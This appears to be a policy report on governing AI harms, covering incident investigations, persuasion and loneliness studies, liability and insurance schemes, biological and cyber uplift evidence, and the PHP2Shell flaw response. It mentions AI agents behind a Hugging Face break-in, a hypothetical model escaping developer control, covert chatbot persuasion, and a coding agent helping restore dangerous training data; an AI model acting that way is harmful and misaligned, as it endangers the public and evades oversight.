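A lawsuit is a poor way to learn from an accident, because anything a company admits may increase what it has to pay. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI therefore want a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their complaint that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate what happened. To protect developers, Arnold and Llerena would limit each investigation to a single incident that meets clear criteria, shield some confidential information and give one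 agency priority.

A bipartisan bill to create a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The government had a similar board for cybersecurity from 2022, but it could not subpoena anyone, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A new board would need subpoena power and members whom a president cannot easily remove.

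### Effects on opinion

Gradual changes in opinion, friendship and hiring do not happen at a single site that investigators can visit, so researchers have to measure them across large groups. Whether a study can show that AI caused a change depends on how it was designed.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

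The AI caused these effects, at least under the conditions of the experiments. Its effects outside them are less certain. People can close a persuasive chatbot, hear the opposite argument from another one, or change their minds back later. The small covert effect also doesn't rule out a large one among people who discuss politics with a chatbot every day, since a chatbot has few chances to argue about a topic that seldom comes up.

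An effect of 1 point could still matter if one company's model talked to most voters, but it would be very hard to detect. Researchers who compared opinions in two groups would need about 39,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of finding it. They would need fewer if they asked the same people before and after, but only a large AI company could easily run such a study on its own product.

A regulator could require companies to run these studies with volunteers and publish the results. It could also ban hidden instructions to promote a political view, and inspectors can check for these by reading the instructions a company gives its model. The ban would be worthwhile because users cannot protect themselves from persuasion they don't notice. But it would not affect open persuasion, which had a far larger effect. Labeling open persuasion would probably do little, since it is already obvious.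 Limits on how much political campaigns spend on AI canvassing might do more, though they would raise difficult questions about free speech.

### AI companions and loneliness

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so AI has not replaced friends for most of them.

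The link with loneliness could arise even if AI companions had no effect on it. Suppose that 20% of young people are lonely, and that 55% of lonely people use a companion, compared with 27.5% of others. Overall, 33% would then use one, as in the survey. One user in three would be lonely, but only about one non-user in seven. Companions would seem to make loneliness two and a half times as common, even though they had caused none of it. Companions might also both attract lonely people and make users lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new town, might lead to both loneliness and AI use.

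To learn whether AI companions make young people lonelier or lonely young people turn to companions, a regulator could pay for a study that follows the same young people for several years and records which came first. It could also have companies offer a daily time limit to a random half of volunteers, then compare the two groups' loneliness six months later. A ban would help young people if companions make them lonelier, but would take away a comfort if they do not.

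Lawmakers can require inexpensive protections before there is evidence on whether chatbots cause suicidal crises. A California law on companion chatbots already requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators will also have to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those figures will not show whether chatbots cause crises, but a sudden rise at one company would give officials a reason to investigate it.

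### Missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

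This is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence for an effect of AI, because it compares the number of jobs with a trend rather than with a similar economy that lacks AI. The gap also depends heavily on the trend. Suppose there were 60 million white-collar jobs in 2019 and the number was growing by 1.5% a year. After seven years there should be 66.6 million. If growth would have slowed to 1.17% a year even without AI, the prediction drops to 65.1 million and the gap disappears.

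The timing also suggests other causes. April 2023 was only five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few companies had reorganised their work around AI. Interest rates had risen sharply, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. AI is very unlikely to have started the decline, but it may well have prolonged it as models improved.

Officials could better identify the cause by requiring large employers to report which tasks they have given to AI, and linking the answers to payroll records. If hiring of junior accountants fell at firms that adopted AI but not at similar firms that had not, AI would be a more likely explanation. But struggling firms might have adopted AI because they were already planning to hire fewer people, so researchers would need to compare firms whose finances and hiring were similar before any of them adopted it.

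If monitoring shows that AI has reduced hiring, blocking one model would do little, because employers can switch to another. A labour ministry could do more with the findings than an AI regulator, by directing help to the occupations where hiring has fallen. In the United States, it would also need to change who qualifies for help, since unemployment insurance generally requires a work history and so does not cover graduates who have not yet been hired.

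## Liability and insurance for losses too large to pay

When monitoring traces an injury to a particular model, the victim may be able to sue the developer. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks argue that such lawsuits, brought under existing liability law, would work better than new rules.

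The economic argument for liability is that a developer that has to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it. Suppose a filter would prevent accidents that cost victims $50 million on average. A developer that has to pay for them will install the filter if it costs $20 million but not if it costs $80 million. No official has to estimate the risk or choose the safeguard, and the developer knows its own model best.

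In most accident cases, courts apply negligence, so whoever caused the harm pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they pay even if they were careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of someone who keeps a tiger. One advantage of strict liability for frontier AI is that a court would not have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology without settled safety practices.

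### The limit set by a firm's assets

Liability works well only if the developer can pay. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected cost to society is $100 billion. The firm can lose only what it has, so its own expected cost is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. A safeguard that costs $5 billion and halves the chance of disaster would save society $50 billion on average, but it would save the firm only $0.5 billion, so the firm would not buy it.

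| Possible loss, at a 1% chance | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

Liability gives a firm too little reason to prevent harm it could not fully pay for, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. The problem is particularly bad for harms with no agreed limit, because once the possible loss exceeds the firm's assets, a loss ten times larger gives the firm no further reason to be careful.

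A company can run out of money without causing a catastrophe. According to Kahn's newsletter, Character.AI, a chatbot company that families had sued over teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In any bankruptcy, people with injury claims usually have to share what is left with other creditors.

### How Price-Anderson works

American nuclear companies had a similar problem in the 1950s. Insurers would cover at most $60 million per plant, and utilities did not want to build reactors that might bankrupt them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and in 2024 extended it to 2065. The act now divides the cost of an accident at a large reactor into layers:

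| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Required insurance | Private insurers, in return for the operator's premiums | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | The operators of all large reactors | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion from 95 reactors |
| Cap on liability | Nobody is liable for more | About $16.3 billion in total |
| Beyond the cap | The government, if Congress votes the money | No fixed amount |

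Operators pay into the pool only after an accident uses up the first layer. Instalments are capped at about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, and victims do not have to prove negligence. If losses exceed the cap, the act commits Congress to consider what further compensation is necessary but does not guarantee full payment.

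Operators have never had to use the pool. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated that compensation and cleanup outside the Fukushima plant would cost about 15 trillion yen, or roughly $100 billion, which is six times the American cap. Japan does not cap an operator's liability, but TEPCO could not cover these costs itself and would have gone bankrupt without government money.

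Critics see Price-Anderson as a subsidy, because operators do not pay to insure against the largest accidents. Nobody knows how big the subsidy is, because estimates depend on assumptions about accidents that hardly ever happen. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that work in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at $600,000 in 2008.

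Supporters reply that the pool makes operators police one another, since each has to pay for the others' accidents. Operators do police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after Three Mile Island and which inspects and grades their plants. In 1987 regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then criticized the plant's owner, which helped push out the owner's top executives.

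However, the pool probably isn't the main reason. Congress created it in 1975, but operators didn't found the institute until 1979, after an accident had turned the public against them. A large reactor sells perhaps $300 million of electricity a year, so its owner has much more to fear from a shutdown than from a $25 million instalment. AI developers may have similar fears. Kahn cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately begun planning for the backlash if AI causes a catastrophe.

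### Strict liability for AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a model bill that would impose strict liability for the worst harms. Developers of general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations would pay if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, caused $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill counts harm from one event or over any 12 months, so it could cover 100 separate deaths in a year, which California's incident-reporting law probably would not.

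Victims could collect the whole amount from any developer that contributed to the model, and that developer could then recover a share from the others. Companies could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. The full bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) applies to training as well as release, and a developer could not escape liability by arguing that its model had acted on its own.

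American judges could reach a similar result without a new law. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that they already have a suitable rule in strict liability for activities, such as blasting, that stay dangerous despite precautions. Courts usually reserve this rule for uncommon activities. Training a frontier model meets that condition, even though using AI is common.

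Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That describes the Hugging Face break-in well, but it fits a terrorist's use of a model less well, because a model that follows the terrorist's instructions does what its user intended. A court might still find the developer liable if it reads "unintended" as unintended by the developer. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposal a floor for the states, so a state could cover such misuse by adding a rule like the Future of Life Institute's.

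Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties also want criminal liability for both makers and users of AI.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. These harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that had published both documents and was merely careless would pay nothing for a disaster of that size, though it could still have to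 pay for a smaller one.

### Insurance and shared liability

Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win, but the $100 billion firm still can't pay more than $100 billion. Compulsory insurance would add money and give an outside insurer a financial reason to check the company. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that American car insurers fund independent safety ratings because they have to pay for crashes. An AI insurer would similarly want accurate tests, whereas an auditor hired by the developer may want to please it.

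For larger losses, *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of cover, modelled partly on the Price-Anderson Act. Developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the government would reinsure extreme losses. This would pay victims, but if the government charged too little for its layer, it would subsidise the most dangerous models.

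Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a different kind of pool, in which AI companies share the liability that one of them cannot pay. If five firms worth $100 billion each did this, they could pay up to $500 billion. They would then bear $5 billion of the $100 billion expected cost, or 5% instead of the 1% that one firm would bear alone. Each would also have a strong reason to watch its rivals, because any one of them could bankrupt the other four. The pool would probably pay less than $500 billion, since a disaster big enough to exhaust it would also reduce the value of every AI company.

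The companies might then form a mutual insurer, owned by its members. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that such an insurer enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. Like a self-regulatory body, it would need compulsory membership so that no developer could threaten to leave.

Investors could supply more money through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends. Investors in these bonds earn interest as long as no disaster happens and lose their money if one does. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. But the whole market was worth about $60 billion at the end of 2025, which would cover 0.6% of a $10 trillion loss.

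### Charging for disasters that did not happen

In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the limit that a developer's assets place on the damages it can pay. When a developer causes a small accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the part of the risk that nobody can insure.

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and does $10 million of damage, and such escapes have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The developer could pay $100 billion of that loss, which leaves $9.9 trillion uncovered. The court would add a thousandth of that shortfall, $9.9 billion, to the $10 million in damages. The developer can afford this, and the prospect of paying it is a reason to prevent escapes.

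A jury would have to make a difficult estimate of the chance and size of a disaster that did not happen. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, the charge would drop to about $1 billion. If it was 1 in 50, the charge would be nearly $200 billion, which the firm could not pay either. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, which would limit the charge to under $100 million. A legislature could instead set a schedule of penalties for near misses. Even then, Weil's approach works only if small accidents come before the large one.

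### What insurers offered in 2026

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that some insurers had begun to exclude AI risks and that specialist insurers and start-ups were starting to offer the missing cover. (Trout was by then a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but had finished the underlying research before joining it.) In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover.

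The new policies mostly cover businesses against ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives a customer wrong information. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold insurance for AI that performs worse than its maker promised. Developers of frontier models have much less cover than they might need. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, which is 0.003% of a $10 trillion loss. One of the newspaper's sources thought the true amount was lower.

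### Proving what a model caused

A victim has to show who caused the harm. According to Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents were responsible for the July break-in, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. Eastland adds that users also shape what a model does, and that there are few precedents for dividing the blame.

Liability is even harder to establish when a model only makes an attack more likely. In a civil case, a victim usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of making a pathogen from 1% to 3%. Two-thirds of successful attacks would not have happened without the model, so a victim could win. If it instead raises the chance from 10% to 15%, only a third would not have happened without it, so every victim could lose, even though this larger increase causes more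 attacks. Courts could fix this by making the developer pay a third of the damage in each case, but they would need good evidence of how much the model had raised the attacker's chances.

Lawmakers can make it easier for victims to prove their case. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes new calls for a replacement. But the EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm, as long as the victim shows that this was likely. An AI law could create a similar presumption against developers that fail to keep proper logs. This would not help someone who never got a job interview because employers used AI instead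 of hiring, since there would be no hiring decision to log.

### Open-weight developers

Strict liability would make developers of open-weight models consider later misuse before they publish. Developers object that they cannot control what other people do with copies, which is true, but they choose whether to publish. The Future of Life Institute would hold them responsible, for five years, for catastrophic harms they could reasonably have foreseen, including those from modified versions.

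A time limit makes sense because old models add less danger as new ones become cheaper. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $600,000 in five years. By then an attacker could probably get the same help elsewhere.

Another option is to move some of the liability to whoever changes the model. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 product liability bill, would treat anyone who substantially modifies an AI system as a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. A person who removes a model's safeguards could therefore be liable, but probably has even less money than the original developer.

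Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. Excluding smaller training runs, as the Future of Life Institute does, would protect most university researchers. Strict liability would not stop a foreign company with no American assets from publishing a dangerous model, and a victim would have little chance of collecting from the company.

### Prices without a record

Insurers can cover a risk with little claims history because a limit on the policy bounds their loss, even when the accident itself has no known bound. Nuclear insurers had hardly any record in 1957 and still offered $60 million. Insurers prefer to set prices from past claims, and AI has no past catastrophes, but they can work from a range of estimates instead. If an AI insurer promises at most $500 million and thinks the yearly chance of paying it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, the expected claim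 is between $0.5 million and $10 million a year. The insurer can charge more than $10 million and accept that it may be overcharging.

Such a wide range makes it hard to reward safety, because an insurer can't offer the right discount for a safeguard without knowing how much it reduces the risk. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. In her 2022 history of it, Josephine Wolff found that insurers had struggled to work out which security measures prevented losses. Schwarcz and Wolff note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that California's SB 53 does not focus on liability, unlike the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

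Terrorism insurance offers a partial solution. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, so Congress agreed to share their largest losses. According to AI Frontiers, the Treasury now writes one detailed attack scenario a year and asks insurers to estimate what they would have to pay. Officials would learn from a similar exercise for AI how large a loss the industry could cover, but not how likely that loss is.

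### Where rules have to take over

Liability can handle harms that are traceable to a developer and small enough for the developer, its insurers and any industry pool to pay for. That includes most break-ins, faulty advice and injuries to individual users. With the five-firm pool, it would include traceable losses up to about $500 billion. Above that amount, lawsuits give developers no further reason to be careful, so the remaining danger needs rules made beforehand. A regulator can require the $100 billion firm to buy the $5 billion safeguard, which would save society $50 billion on average but which the firm would not buy because of the threat of lawsuits alone.

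Following those rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits. Officials will overlook some dangers that the developer knows about, and immunity would remove its reason to fix them. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise treats liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, as the backstop to rules made in advance.

A regulator could require each developer to show how large a loss it could pay, counting its insurance and its share of any pool. If testers find that a model could plausibly cause a larger loss, the developer should need permission to release it. A $100 billion company could avoid this requirement by buying more insurance, but only if an insurer were willing to sell it.

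## Biological and cyber capabilities compared

A cyberattack or an engineered pathogen could each cause a loss too large for any developer to pay. AI companies' safety policies usually list the two dangers side by side, and one model can add to both. But a regulator who treats them alike will probably be too lenient with one or too strict with the other, because the answers to five basic questions differ so much:

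| Question | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| How often does harm occur? | Every day | Rarely, especially from deliberate attacks |
| How large can it grow? | Usually one organisation or product, but some attacks reach thousands at once | From a few deaths to many millions, because some pathogens spread by themselves |
| How fast do defenders recover? | Hours to months, if they install the repair | Months to years, if they need a new vaccine or drug |
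| Can people reverse the harm? | Mostly, but not stolen secrets or deaths | Hardly ever |
| How much does the same capability help defence? | A great deal, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it | Somewhat, because it speeds up research on vaccines and treatments |

Officials and insurers have a long record of cyberattacks to work from. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide and is probably the most costly cyberattack so far. Attacks with pathogens have been few and mostly small. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. But the World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which shows how much harm a contagious pathogen can do, whatever its origin.

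### Rules for dangerous pathogen research

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an organism so that it gains a new property. Most of this work is harmless, but a small part makes pathogens more dangerous, for example to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. The American government controls it mainly through research funding.

A 2024 federal policy on biological research combined two earlier sets of rules and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, Trump accused the Biden administration of overseeing dangerous research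 too loosely. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, the order effectively ended federal funding for such research in certain foreign countries and had agencies suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready.

The science office approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. By then, laboratories had worked under temporary instructions for over a year. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and for some research abroad. Everyone involved in a project must review it and attest that it is not prohibited before money is released or work begins, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's emergency preparedness agency. An independent outside body will assess potentially dangerous projects. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government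 Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds that all life sciences research will face stricter review and reporting.

The main change is in what triggers the rules. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that earlier rules centred on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on what the research could lead to. Research is dangerous if it makes an organism more harmful in any of seven ways, which include spreading more easily and resisting treatment (Clemson University, *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

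A list of organisms is easy to check, much like a training-compute threshold, but it leaves out any organism that nobody has made yet. The new test can cover such organisms, which matters more now that AI can propose them. However, the test requires scientists to predict the result of an experiment before they run it, and a cautious university may refuse work that the policy allows.

Controlling research through funding also misses privately funded work. A company that designs viruses on a computer with investors' money has no federal grant to lose, so the funding ban does not apply to it. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports that private researchers may still face new oversight and reporting standards.

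### Screening DNA orders

Someone with a design for a pathogen still needs the physical material, and most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers. Many suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Pappas notes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that this screening is voluntary. It mostly covers honest customers, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

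Compulsory screening would cost little compared with the harm it might prevent. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, one of them from an attacker who has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. If screening catches 95% of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, staff would investigate about 10,000 false alarms a year. At $100 each, these would cost $1 million, compared with an expected saving of $9.5 billion. Screening would still be worthwhile if the attacker's chance of success were a thousand times lower.

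Screening also works whichever model helped the attacker, including a stolen or downloaded one. However, AI can help people get past the screening. In 2025, according to Pappas, Microsoft found that screening had missed toxic protein sequences generated by AI. Software patches then reduced the problem. So at least one biological defence can be repaired about as quickly as a computer program, but only if defenders find the gap before attackers do.

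### Whether chatbots help novices in the laboratory

METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025 an OpenAI model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The result did not show whether an untrained person could use such a model to do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial on this question. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without their safety filters. For eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that stood in for the main steps of making a virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

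Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The trial had too few successes to show much about whether chatbots helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. People with chatbots also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Based on this trial, a very large effect from mid-2025 models is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. The work was easier in one respect than it would be for a real attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials.

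*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) casts doubt on a common interpretation of the result, that the main barrier is hands-on skill, which nobody can learn from text. It uses the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks to examine one task that began with a planning step people could do entirely on a computer. In the original results, 56 of the 60 chatbot users who got that far seemed to have planned correctly, and only 12 then succeeded in the laboratory. But the chatbots had often given wrong advice, and the notebooks showed that only 29 users had used a plan that could have worked.

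On those figures, up to 41% of people with a workable plan succeeded, not 21%. If a better chatbot had given all 60 participants a workable plan and they had done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

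Newer models still plan unreliably, though. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an October test of laboratory planning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of the tasks that required developing a full protocol. Given ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of 50 at least once. An experienced biologist might recognise the good plan among ten, but a novice probably could not. All the hands-on trials described here tested novices, so they may have left out the people AI helps most.

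The gains on written problems are much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 novices, some of whom had up to 13 hours for a problem. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of four tests. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. According to a critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, the study involved no laboratory work, and accuracy with models was still only about 17%.

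*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with employees who had no laboratory experience. Such studies can take months to plan and run, which helps explain why there are so few.

Experts did badly at predicting the main trial's result. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 specialists and forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was that 27% of people with chatbots would succeed. The virologists were furthest off, at 40%. After seeing the result, the group lowered its estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that chatbots made novices five times as likely to succeed.

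The need for hands-on skill may also be less of a safeguard in future. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Automation could reduce the need for skill further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. But people built, stocked and repaired the laboratory, and nobody has tested whether it would let a novice do dangerous work.

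### Models that design organisms

Chatbots mainly give more people access to what experts already know. Specialised biological models, which are trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, could let experts make something new. So chatbots are more likely to increase the number of attacks, while biological models are more likely to increase the harm that the worst attack could do.

Pappas describes how scientists have already used such a model to design working viruses that do not exist in nature. The viruses infect only the bacterium *E. coli* and are more than 90% similar to known ones. As a precaution, the model's developers had left viruses that infect plants or animals out of the training data. Similar designs could one day kill bacteria that resist antibiotics.

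Leaving data out of a model's training is a weak safeguard once the model is public, because other people can add the data back. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports an experiment in which someone without biological expertise did this to an open model in one weekend, using an AI coding agent that never refused. The experiment shows that regulators cannot assess chatbots and design models separately, since a chatbot can supply the skill needed to use a design model. It does not show that the altered model could design a working human virus.

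Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and colleagues want to restrict access to the most dangerous training data in tiers, somewhat like biosafety levels for laboratories. The restrictions would apply before training, when officials can still prevent an irreversible release. But Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Pappas that nobody knows how training data translates into ability. A model might work out a dangerous virus from data about harmless relatives, in which case restricting the dangerous data would achieve little. Berke also said that American lawmakers seem to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act.

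### Software flaws in 2026

By mid-November 2026, companies and researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before.

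That steady share is only partly reassuring, because the number of exploited flaws still grows with the total. If attackers exploit 1.4% of 50,000 flaws one year and 1.4% of 100,000 the next, the number exploited rises from 700 to 1,400. But a company that could tell which 1.4% to fix first could put off fixing most of the rest.

People are finding software flaws much faster than they can fix them. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4% were marked as fixed, though some reports were probably recent and some repairs may be missing from the ledger. A small team that receives 50 valid reports a week and can fix 10 will be more than 2,000 behind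 after a year.

### The PHP emergency

PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, had two flaws that could let an attacker run commands on other people's servers. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) traces one of them to a security audit in 2024. PHP's volunteers and staff knew of no way to exploit it fully, and every repair they considered risked breaking websites or slowing them down, so work on it repeatedly stalled.

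AI changed that calculation. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which had used AI in its work on PHP, reported both flaws and showed how serious they were. OpenAI and two security companies found the same flaws in their own audits. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that funds much of the language's development, made the repair its top priority and sent it privately to large web hosts and software distributors before releasing it publicly.

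The secrecy began to fail in the last few days. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) reports that security researchers saw the first attempted attacks on 17 October. Rumours then spread online, Calif published a revealing video by mistake, and the foundation accuses another company, Chainguard, of publishing the fix early. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day, to 21 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

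*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. If the attempts on 17 October were the first, defenders were about two months ahead. But attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves, and several teams of defenders had already shown that the flaws could be found independently.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits the coordinated release with largely preventing mass attacks, but also credits luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Some break-ins did occur, and Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls after pursuing targets in four countries. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described a similarly mixed picture.

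By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of victims cannot settle the question, because a good defence and a false alarm would both leave few victims. The confirmed break-ins suggest the danger was real, and owners whose websites were offline for a day lost much less than those whose customers' records were stolen.

The case also shows the limits of patching. Greig cites an estimate that around half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive the fix. At least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions so old that the PHP project no longer repairs them. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November researchers found another flaw that reopened the same line of attack.

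### Giving defenders a head start

Under staged access, a developer first gives a new model to defenders, such as software makers and security teams, and releases it more widely after they have time to fix the flaws they find with it. The voluntary American review of frontier models is partly based on this idea, since trusted partners get early access. The PHP Foundation staged access to a repair in a similar way.

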